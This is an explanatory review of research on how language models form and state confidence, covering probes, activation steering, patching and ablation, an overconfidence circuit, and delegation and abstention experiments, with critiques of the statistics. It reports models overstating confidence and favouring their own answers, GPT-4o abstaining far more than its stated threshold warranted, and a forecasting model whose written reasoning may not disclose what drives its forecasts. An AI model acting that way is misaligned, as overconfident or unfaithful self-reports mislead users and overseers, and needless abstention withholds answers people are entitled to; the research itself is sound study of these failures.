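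To see why, suppose that two of the activations, x₁ and x₂, both rise on easy questions and have a correlation of 0.9. One probe uses only x₁, so its weights are (1, 0). The other uses only x₂, with weights (0, 1). The weight vectors are exactly orthogonal, yet the two probes' predictions have a correlation of 0.9. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the predictions of probes A and B is

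(w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

The covariance-weighted cosine equals the plain cosine when all activations vary equally and independently, which is far from true in language models. Ying and colleagues used the weighted version to compare their truth probes. It predicted how well a probe trained in one domain would work in another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine.

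To settle the matter, one would run both probes on the same held-out questions and compare the correlation between their predictions with the correlation between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If stated confidence and accuracy have a correlation of only 0.3, the predictions of two perfect probes will also have a correlation of 0.3. In that case, the weak correlation between the probes only reflects the fact that the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, and does not explain it.

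Miao and Ungar report part of this analysis in an appendix. They used one set of activations to extract ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. The average angle between the two groups was 76° to 80°, compared with 79° for random groups. However, angles have the same weakness as the plain cosine.

Their other tests took the covariance into account. They looked for the combinations of accuracy directions and confidence directions whose values were most strongly correlated across questions. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed the ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R². When they removed the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%.

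This is good evidence against a strong linear overlap, and much better evidence than the cosine of 0.04, but a correlation of up to 0.40 still indicates some overlap. The tests may also have missed part of it, because their accuracy directions had an R² of about 0.3 at best, compared with 0.55 in the main result. The appendix does not compare these figures with the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy themselves.

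### Solving and rating in one prompt

Miao and Ungar also compared two contrastive directions, each computed as the average activation in one group of cases minus the average in another. One direction compared high with low stated confidence, and the other compared high with low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances of getting it right.

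The +0.26 is consistent with the near-zero cosine between the weight vectors, because a probe's weights need not point along the difference between the averages. A probe also uses some activations only to cancel noise in others. For the probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained, the median cosine between the weights and the corresponding difference was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

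A value of −0.63 is too large to be chance, so the two prompts seem to put the model in different states. Reasoning is probably not the cause. The instructions in the joint prompt are to rate confidence first and then solve the problem, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has done any reasoning. The prompts also end differently. The confidence-only prompt stops at "Confidence:", where the model must produce a number next, while the joint prompt ends with the format for the final answer.

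The sign could also reflect the ratings. If, under the joint prompt, the model gives higher ratings to problems it tends to fail, the high-confidence group will contain many low-accuracy cases, and the two contrasts will point in opposite directions. This would be a real and harmful failure, but one could detect it without activations by comparing the ratings with the answers.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers an indirect check on reasoning contamination. In one reasoning model, stated confidence tended to be lower when reasoning was longer (correlation −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for difficulty). The paper calls this consistent with reasoning contamination, but also with the simpler explanation that hard questions need more tokens and get lower confidence ratings. The simpler explanation fits better. If models mistake effort for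 engagement and become more confident on hard problems, as Miao and Ungar suggest, confidence would rise with reasoning length.

### A forecasting model

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict world events. The model reads a question, usually with five news articles, then reasons, answers, and gives the probability that its answer is right. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer was correct and compared those predictions with the model's stated probabilities. They repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

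| Model | AUROC of probe | AUROC of stated probability | ECE of probe | ECE of stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecaster, the probe was better calibrated than the stated probabilities but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Relabelling the stated probabilities could fix this, as it could for the imaginary model B. The probe had learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the stated probabilities had not been adjusted using any. Sarfati and colleagues did adjust the model's confidence ratings in a separate test on maths problems. For a model already trained to state calibrated confidence, the adjusted ratings had a slightly lower ECE than the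 probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe had the highest AUROC of all the signals.

The GLM models are better evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated confidence, because their probes also had a higher AUROC than the stated confidence did. But GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning often contained a draft of the answer. On the 423 responses without a draft, the probe's advantage was 0.055, and the margin of error included zero. In a similar check on GLM-4.5-Air, the probe kept an advantage of 0.110.

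The team then tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning shows what its forecasts depend on. They removed one article at a time and compared the average stated probability over three runs with the average for the full prompt. The average moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. Shifts in the stated probability correlated much more strongly with shifts in the probe's estimate (a rank correlation of 0.57, which includes a second experiment with fabricated articles) than with changes in the reasoning (0.22).

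The 23% is hard to interpret. The team measured changes in reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, which can miss a small but important change in wording. Averages over three runs are also noisy. If single forecasts varied between runs with a standard deviation of just 6.5 points, about 35% of the comparisons would show a shift of more than five points by chance, the same share as observed. If a shift was only noise, there was nothing to disclose in the reasoning. The probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases, but if it read the same runs, it could have followed the same noise.

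When the team instead inserted a fabricated article, the model usually adopted the false evidence and mentioned it. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5% of the questions.

In another experiment, the team made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section, then compared the results with its normal forecasts. The model's stated confidence on each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On 67% of the questions, its immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Forecasts therefore seem largely fixed before reasoning begins, though this is truer of the confidence than of the answers.

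The probe results on the 8B model are consistent with this. The probes already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. They may partly detect whether the articles contain the answer, since the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained it and only 26% to 33% when they did not.

### Information the model may not use

A probe trained to predict correctness may instead track something correlated with it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and then had the model answer again. The probe's estimate of correctness rose for 79 of the 80 questions the model got wrong both times. On this model, the probe seemed to track how settled an answer was rather than whether it was true, but the pattern did not hold on four other models.

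Even a probe that tracks accuracy well shows only that the information is present in the activations. The researcher fits the probe's weights using thousands of marked answers, and the model's later layers may not combine the same numbers in the same way when the model writes "80%". For example, the activations might encode that a question concerns an obscure subject because the model needs this to answer it, but the model might not use that information when it states its confidence. Kirin states that nothing in the looped-model experiments shows that the model uses what the probe reads.

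This limit also applies to Miao and Ungar's claim of a readout failure. Their correlation of 0.80 shows that an outsider with labelled answers can estimate the model's accuracy from its activations, but not that the model has formed such an estimate itself and failed to report it. Showing this would take experiments that change the activations and check whether the model's stated confidence changes too.

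## Changing activations to find what produces the stated number

Researchers use five methods to change a model's activations while it is running, and each gives different evidence about what produces the stated number.

### Five ways to intervene

Suppose a model reads the question about the 1904 Olympics, the answer "St Louis" and a request to rate that answer, and replies "Likely". Within each layer of the network, a step called attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

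Steering adds a direction v to the activations h at one token and layer:

h′ = h + αv

For v, researchers often use the contrastive direction between answers with high and low ratings. The constant α sets the strength of the change. If adding v raises the rating and subtracting it lowers it, the activations at that point can influence the rating. But the model may not normally rely on them, because a large change to the activations can have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

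Patching tests whether one place holds enough information to produce the rating (sufficiency). The researchers run the model normally and save its activations. They then run it again with the answer scrambled, which makes the rating collapse, and restore the saved activations at a single token and layer. They measure how much of the rating comes back:

recovery = (patched − scrambled) / (normal − scrambled)

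Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the information at that place (necessity). Researchers replace the activations there with their average over many questions, which removes everything specific to the current question. If the rating changes, the model needed that information. If the rating stays the same, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

Swapping replaces the activations with those from another question. If activations from an answer rated "No chance" lower the rating of St Louis, they may carry information about confidence. The swap could also lower the rating just by disrupting the model, so researchers need a control that swaps activations between answers with similar ratings.

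Attention blocking traces the route that information takes. Researchers set the attention between two tokens to zero, so that information can no longer pass directly from the earlier token to the later one.

### On request or in advance

Kumaran and colleagues used all five methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to test two hypotheses. The just-in-time hypothesis is that a model computes its confidence only when asked for it, by looking back at the question and answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence while processing the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked.

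Most of the experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a newline, instructions for choosing one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". Gemma had to reply with a label immediately, without reasoning. It had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

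The newline comes before the instructions, and information cannot flow backwards, so the activations there cannot reflect the request for a rating. Steering at the newline should therefore change the rating if the cached retrieval hypothesis is right, but not if the just-in-time hypothesis is right. Under cached retrieval, it should also work at earlier layers than steering at the final colon, where the model produces the label.

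In these experiments Gemma read its answer in the prompt instead of writing it. Kumaran and colleagues point out that identical text produces identical activations whether the model reads or writes it. But when Gemma first answered, the confidence instructions were at the start of the prompt, so the two contexts were not identical. The experiments therefore directly show only what the model computes when it rereads an answer.

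### Steering, patching and ablation

To find the steering direction, the team compared 25 answers rated "Almost certain" with 25 rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then steered Gemma on 200 other questions, half with high ratings and half with low.

Steering at the newline moved the ratings up or down as intended and worked best at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, at an earlier colon inside the instructions, or at the last token before the answer. Cached retrieval predicts this pattern.

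For patching, the team replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest label. Restoring the newline's activations at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, which would bring a rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 back up to about 0.27. Restoring the next token's activations instead recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon's activations at late layers recovered almost everything, as expected, since the model computes the label from them.

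Mean ablation gave similar results. Ablating the newline disrupted some ratings, most of all at layer 25, and ablating the final colon disrupted some after layer 30. Ablating the token after the newline had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues expected only a partial recovery, because they restored one token at one layer while the scrambled answer still affected all the others. They accept that cached retrieval may be only one of several overlapping mechanisms.

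Interventions can also mislead by putting the network into a state it never normally reaches. The team compared the altered activations with the natural variation between questions and concluded that they stayed within it. Their figures do not quite support this for the stronger steering, because the steered activations at the newline had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, whereas 90% of natural pairs fell between 0.998 and 1.000. But equally large changes at the next token did not change the ratings, so disruption alone cannot explain the effect at the newline.

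### Swapping activations between questions

The newline's activations might affect the rating because they describe the answer, not because they contain an evaluation of it. The team tested this by moving the activations between questions. They used 400 trials with high ratings and 400 with low ones, and gave each trial activations from both a high-rated and a low-rated donor trial. Donor and recipient trials had questions and answers of similar length.

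Activations from low-rated donors lowered high ratings, and activations from high-rated donors raised low ones. Both changes were larger than those from donors with similar ratings, and they peaked at layer 26. Swapping the token after the newline had no such effect.

So the model uses information at the newline that is common to answers with similar ratings, even when their content differs. This information could be an estimate of whether the answer is right, or something broader, such as how familiar the subject is, because high-rated answers probably tend to be about better-known subjects.

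### The route to the rating

For attention blocking, the team mainly used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. They blocked attention across 12 consecutive layers at a time and counted how often Gemma's digit changed.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | – |
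| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Final colon reading the newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Blocking the final colon's direct access to both the question and the answer changed no more ratings than the control did, so the colon does not seem to depend on that access. It does get information from the newline, which gets information from the answer at earlier layers. This suggests that information about confidence passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

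In the longer prompt with ten labels, blocking the colon from attending to the newline had no effect. More than a hundred tokens separate the two, and the information can travel through them. When the team blocked every later token from attending to the last token of the answer, 50% of the ratings changed. When they let only the newline attend to it, 20% changed. The newline can therefore pass on most of the information from that token that affects the rating.

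However, blocking all later tokens from reading the newline also changed only 20% of the ratings, so other tokens can evidently partly substitute for it. The experiments rule out just-in-time computation at the final colon, but the model could still evaluate the answer at some of the earlier instruction tokens, once the request has appeared. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway, not the only one. The evidence for its dominance is weaker than the evidence that confidence is available in advance, which is strong.

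### More than log-probability

The team also tested whether the stored information is just the log-probability of the answer, as a first-order account would suggest. They computed six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the mean, the minimum and the variance. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

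The 38% may be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, a probe on the activations at the newline, with a different penalty on its weights, explained about 75% of the variance. For comparison, Gemma's ratings of the same answers in two separate runs correlated at 0.63, so one set of ratings explains about 40% of the variance in the other.

The mean log-probability still predicted correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for the stated ratings, but it was a poor predictor of how Gemma would rate the answers.

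Steering, patching and ablating activations at the last token before the answer had no effect on the model's stated confidence. Those activations determine the probabilities of the answer's first token, so the rating should have changed if it were a direct readout of those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a separate, second-order evaluation of its answer.

The evidence counts against a simple readout of log-probability. But the extra 38% is variance in the ratings, not in accuracy, and some of it may reflect biases, such as a tendency to give higher ratings on certain subjects. The steering experiments can't settle this, because the team built the direction by comparing ratings. For the same reason, they don't test Miao and Ungar's claim that models have information about their accuracy but fail to use it. A test would require steering along a direction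 that tracks accuracy and checking whether the ratings change.

### Other models, and whether this is introspection

The main findings held when Gemma gave ratings from 0 to 100, and when it answered maths problems and multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions, swaps raised low ratings much more than they lowered high ones, possibly because Gemma gave mostly high ratings. The main findings also held in Qwen2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect.

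The reasoning model Magistral Small 24B was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at the newline after its answer, but ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the token after it. Probes could predict the rating from many points in the written reasoning, and they did as well at the last token of the reasoning as at the newline. The model therefore seems to store the information in several places and not to need the copy at the newline.

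The team did not test whether small changes in wording, or telling the model to sound uncertain, would affect the stored confidence or only how the model reports it. They also have not identified which parts of the attention mechanism retrieve the stored confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a strong sense. Their swaps show what Lindsey calls grounding, because the rating changed with the model's internal state while the text stayed the same. The swaps don't show that the model is judging itself, because the experiments used only Gemma's own answers and it might evaluate someone else's answer in the same way. Kumaran later found that activations just after the answer also predict whether a model will abstain.

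### A circuit for overconfidence

A model could evaluate its answers fairly well and still overstate its confidence if part of the network raised the number before the model stated it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts that do this. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on factual questions from PopQA, NQOpen and the multiple-choice test MMLU. The models answered each question, then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

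The team took questions that a model had answered incorrectly and replaced its answer in the text with the correct one before asking for the rating. To measure the effect, they compared the logits of high ratings, such as 70 to 99, with those of low ratings, such as 0 to 30. This comparison can detect shifts in confidence too small to change the number the model writes. It also varies smoothly with the activations, which the next step requires.

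A circuit is a set of network components that together produce some behaviour. To find the one behind high confidence, the team estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the shift. For each connection, they took the difference in its activation between the original and altered prompts, and multiplied it by how strongly the confidence measure responds to that activation. They averaged this response over a series of steps between the two prompts. This approximation takes far less compute than patching thousands of connections one at a time.

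The highest-scoring components were mostly middle- and late-layer feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten on PopQA were nine feed-forward blocks between layers 18 and 27 and one attention head, a unit that passes information between tokens. Nine of these ten were also in the top ten on NQOpen.

A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B complicates the interpretation. On one question, about Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had wrongly answered "architect". The team substituted four kinds of answer, and all lowered confidence by about the same amount.

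| Substituted answer | Example | Average change in the logit measure | Top ten components shared with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Same meaning, different words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible but wrong | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated, similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses confidence in whatever the model answered, and is largely insensitive to whether the answer is true. However, they kept only cases where the true answer lowered the model's confidence, which makes some insensitivity to truth unavoidable. If a model has wrongly learned that Feilden was an architect, it should also give lower ratings to every other occupation, including the right one. The result is therefore compatible with the kind of evaluation Kumaran and colleagues propose, based on wrong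 information.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested whether six open models favour an answer because it is theirs, by keeping the answer the same and changing who appeared to have given it. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without further training.

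Zhao and colleagues used the same method to find the components that retrieve facts. In Qwen2.5-3B, three of the top ten components for retrieval were also in the top ten for confidence. By contrast, *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used eight models and five datasets and found that uncertainty arises in the same parts of a model as the accuracy of its answers. Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Teplica and colleagues used P(IK) probes, which estimate from the activations whether the model knows the answer, while Zhao and colleagues traced the number the model states. A model could compute whether it knows the answer along with the answer itself, then distort that estimate when stating a number.

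### Low ECE from constant confidence

On PopQA, mean-ablating only the top ten components cut Llama-3.2-3B's ECE from about 0.57 to 0.018, a reduction of 97%. Steering the same components against the overconfidence direction brought it down to 0.020 at the best strength. By these figures, the model seems to have gone from badly overconfident to almost perfectly calibrated.

But the imaginary model A also had an ECE of 0, because it always stated its overall accuracy. Llama answered about 20% of the PopQA questions correctly, so a constant rating of 20% would have a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

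| Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering at strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Always stating 20% | 0 | 0.16 |

The ablated model did no better than the constant rating on either score. Lower ratings could therefore account for almost all of its improvement, even if it had little or no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The comparison depends on the exact accuracy, and at 22% the constant rating would have a Brier score of 0.172, slightly worse than the ablated model's. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, so there is no direct evidence that discrimination improved, and ablation may have made it worse.

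Steering at strength 0.5 has a worse ECE but is probably more useful. Its Brier score of 0.146 is lower than any constant rating could achieve at 20% accuracy, so the ratings must still carry some information about which answers are right. This does not show that steering added the information, because the original ratings may have contained as much or more.

Mean ablation worked much less well in other tests. On MMLU, it reduced Llama's ECE only from 0.171 to 0.166 and slightly worsened its Brier score. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut ECE from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA, but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQOpen. Llama's near-perfect result on PopQA may therefore be partly luck, in that the lowered ratings happened to fall near the model's accuracy.

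Platt scaling reduced ECE more than either ablation or steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. It leaves the network unchanged and fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a probability of being right. When fitted to half of the marked answers and tested on the other half, it reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. Zhao and colleagues present their interventions as a complement to such methods. Platt scaling does not improve discrimination either, because the curve normally keeps the ratings in the same order.

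### Lowering only the doubtful ratings

An intervention that lowers every confidence rating also lowers the justified ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, tried to avoid this by intervening only when an answer was probably wrong. Their models solved maths problems and then answered "yes" or "no" to whether they were confident. The researchers used the probability of "yes" as the rating.

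In Qwen3-4B, a probe at layer 18 estimates whether a confident answer is wrong. If its estimate, s, is at least 0.5, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers. Otherwise, s counts as zero and nothing changes. Each head's output z becomes

z′ = (1 + (g − 1)s) z

where g is a number learned for that head. If g is 0.2 and the probe's estimate is 0.9, the head keeps 28% of its normal output. The intervention takes place after the model has written its answer, so it cannot change the answer itself.

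| | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before and after | 0.219 → 0.117 | 0.263 → 0.169 |
| AUROC before and after | 0.665 → 0.903 | 0.768 → 0.817 |
| Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | 82.2% | 52.5% |
| Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" | 10.8% | 11.6% |

Discrimination clearly improved here, which a constant rating could not achieve. Intervening at several tokens before the rating worked even better for Qwen, reducing ECE to 0.092 while changing only 5.1% of the justified "yes" ratings.

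The gain depends on the probe, which Li and colleagues trained on marked answers to 5,000 problems. The intervention uses the probe's output to change the rating, so the higher AUROC mostly reflects what the probe learned from those marks. The result still shows that the activations contained information missing from the original ratings, and that an intervention can make the later layers express it.

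## Checking stated confidence against what the model then does

A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should be able to act on that information. If it is unsure that St Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics, it could decline to answer, pass the question to someone better informed, or reconsider. This behavior needs a separate test from the ones so far, because a model might state well-calibrated percentages and still answer every question, or state 95% confidence every time and still decline the questions it would get wrong.

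Choices avoid some of the problems with ratings, because the model doesn't have to put its doubt into words or use a scale on which its ratings may bunch at a few values. But a model may decline a question just because it looks hard, as an animal may avoid a stimulus that has led to failure before, so experiments on choices need controls too.

### Delegating to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the animal experiments so that models never have to report their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to an imaginary teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is.

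Ackerman had already given each model the same questions without a teammate. A model that uses its uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong in that baseline test. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, answered hard science questions and obscure factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form.

Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure the relationship left after removing what other variables explain, to control for questions that merely look hard. These variables included topic, length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

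Many models still delegated questions they had got wrong more often than those they had got right, but the highest partial correlation was only 0.3. Correctness is a harsh standard because a model cannot delegate well if its internal signal predicts correctness poorly. When Ackerman instead used the entropy of the model's baseline probabilities over the answer options, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

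Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well as these signals did, and models sometimes used those features wrongly. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on such questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team was ever more accurate than both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short factual answers.

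Models can delegate poorly for reasons other than poor self-knowledge. Some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering. The models also changed their baseline answers on nearly 30% of the questions they didn't delegate, so their uncertainty may have differed between the baseline test and the game.

Ackerman also asked the models to rate their confidence. In most cases, the ratings depended more on surface features and less on entropy than the delegation choices did.

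A strong preference for one answer could also make a model less likely to output the "delegate" token, even if the model made no judgement about its uncertainty. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it chose to. The effect was smaller but generally remained in the models tested, which Ackerman had selected because they did well in the main game.

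### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game gives a model a question from the baseline test again, along with a statement that its earlier answer was wrong and a request for a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so to comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered.

Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, a control prompt says that the earlier response was lost in transmission. The score is

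(change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the control, it scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its choice. If it chose at random, its accuracy on questions it had previously got wrong would be at chance level. If it picked implausible options, it would not favour its second choice from the baseline test. Adding noise would raise the entropy of its answers. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed none of these signs on either multiple-choice set.

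Even so, models changed their answers more often when they had been less certain at baseline. If they were predicting their own answers, they should have found it easiest to avoid the ones they were surest of. They may have some ability to anticipate an answer, but they do not seem to use it as a person would.

### Declining to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether confidence causes a model to abstain. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added a fifth option to abstain, GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

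The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option in the first round, after dividing the logits by a constant fitted on other questions. This calibrated confidence predicted whether GPT-4o would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, its meaning, or how easily a search found relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

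They then steered Gemma 3 27B on new questions. It abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The paper attributes about two-thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence between the answers and the option to abstain.

This is weaker causal evidence than it seems, because the steering direction partly encodes the choice to abstain. The researchers built the direction by comparing cases where the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining by a large margin with cases where the margin was small. Adding it at the token where the model chooses whether to abstain could therefore change the abstention rate even if confidence played no part. The two-thirds figure has a similar problem, because the measure of confidence behind it includes the probability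 of abstaining.

In another test, the prompt told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first round still predicted which questions it declined. But it was far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly abstained with the same prompt, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

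The models had also given verbal ratings of their confidence after the first round. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than log-probability did. But in all four models, they helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for log-probability and difficulty. The ratings were therefore related to the models' behavior in a way that log-probability did not explain.

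### Detecting and correcting errors

The error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern. Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence predicted its verdicts on its own trivia answers much better than log-probability did. The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Gemma's verdicts on its answers affected whether it changed them. When asked to answer again, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma used greedy decoding both times, so the improvement did not come from random sampling.

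Activations at the newline after the answer contained more information than log-probability or stated confidence. Among wrong answers, a probe on these activations predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of signals from its output. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe also predicted which new answers would be right, though only weakly (AUROC 0.61), while log-probability and confidence did not. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has information about whether it can fix an error.

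### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence predicts a model's behaviour better than it predicts whether the model's answer is correct. In the first phase, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in response to a separate prompt, with no indication that a decision will follow. In the second phase, it receives the question and its answer again and chooses whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The standard prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option.

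Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B (in thinking mode) reasoned first. All eight models answered factual questions and MMLU-Pro, and the reasoning models also took two harder tests, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

For each confidence signal, Kumaran computed two AUROCs on the same answers:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

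The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model keeps has higher confidence than one it withholds. On the factual questions, Gemma 4's labelled ratings had an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention but only 0.53 for correctness, a gap of about +0.26. The table shows the gaps for the models without reasoning.

| Model and questions | Labelled ratings | Numeric ratings | Calibrated log-probability |
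|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, factual | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4, factual | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, factual | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3, factual | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | – | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The missing value is for the ratings that were almost all 100. Log-probability also had clear gaps for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on the factual questions, so the contrast between the signals does not always hold. For the reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

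The gap averaged +0.16 for stated confidence across all models, tests, rating formats and two versions of the abstention prompt. For log-probability, it was not significantly different from zero. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

### Why the gap proves little by itself

A positive gap also appears when confidence is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 80% and gets 40 of them right, and rates another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. It withholds every answer rated below 70%. The ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but their AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because 30 of the answers rated at 60% are right and 10 of those rated at 80% are wrong. The gap is +0.38, even though the ratings measure only the chance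 of being right.

The near-zero gap for log-probability is also inconclusive. If a model bases its decisions and its ratings on the same judgement, log-probability will predict the decisions only to the extent that it is related to that judgement.

Kumaran recognises this problem and compares two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy signal of the truth, and the model abstains when that confidence falls below a threshold. In the second, stated confidence also contains a component that reflects commitment and is unrelated to correctness.

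### Removing what log-probability explains

To separate the accounts, Kumaran used calibrated log-probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. For the models without reasoning, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from log-probability, and kept what the line did not explain:

residual = stated confidence − (a + b × calibrated log-probability)

Kumaran argues that the residual should predict neither correctness nor abstention under the first account, because it is only noise, but should predict abstention and not correctness under the second. For labelled ratings, the residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which seems to favour the second account. In the reverse analysis, the part of log-probability that ratings did not explain predicted both, with a median AUROC of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

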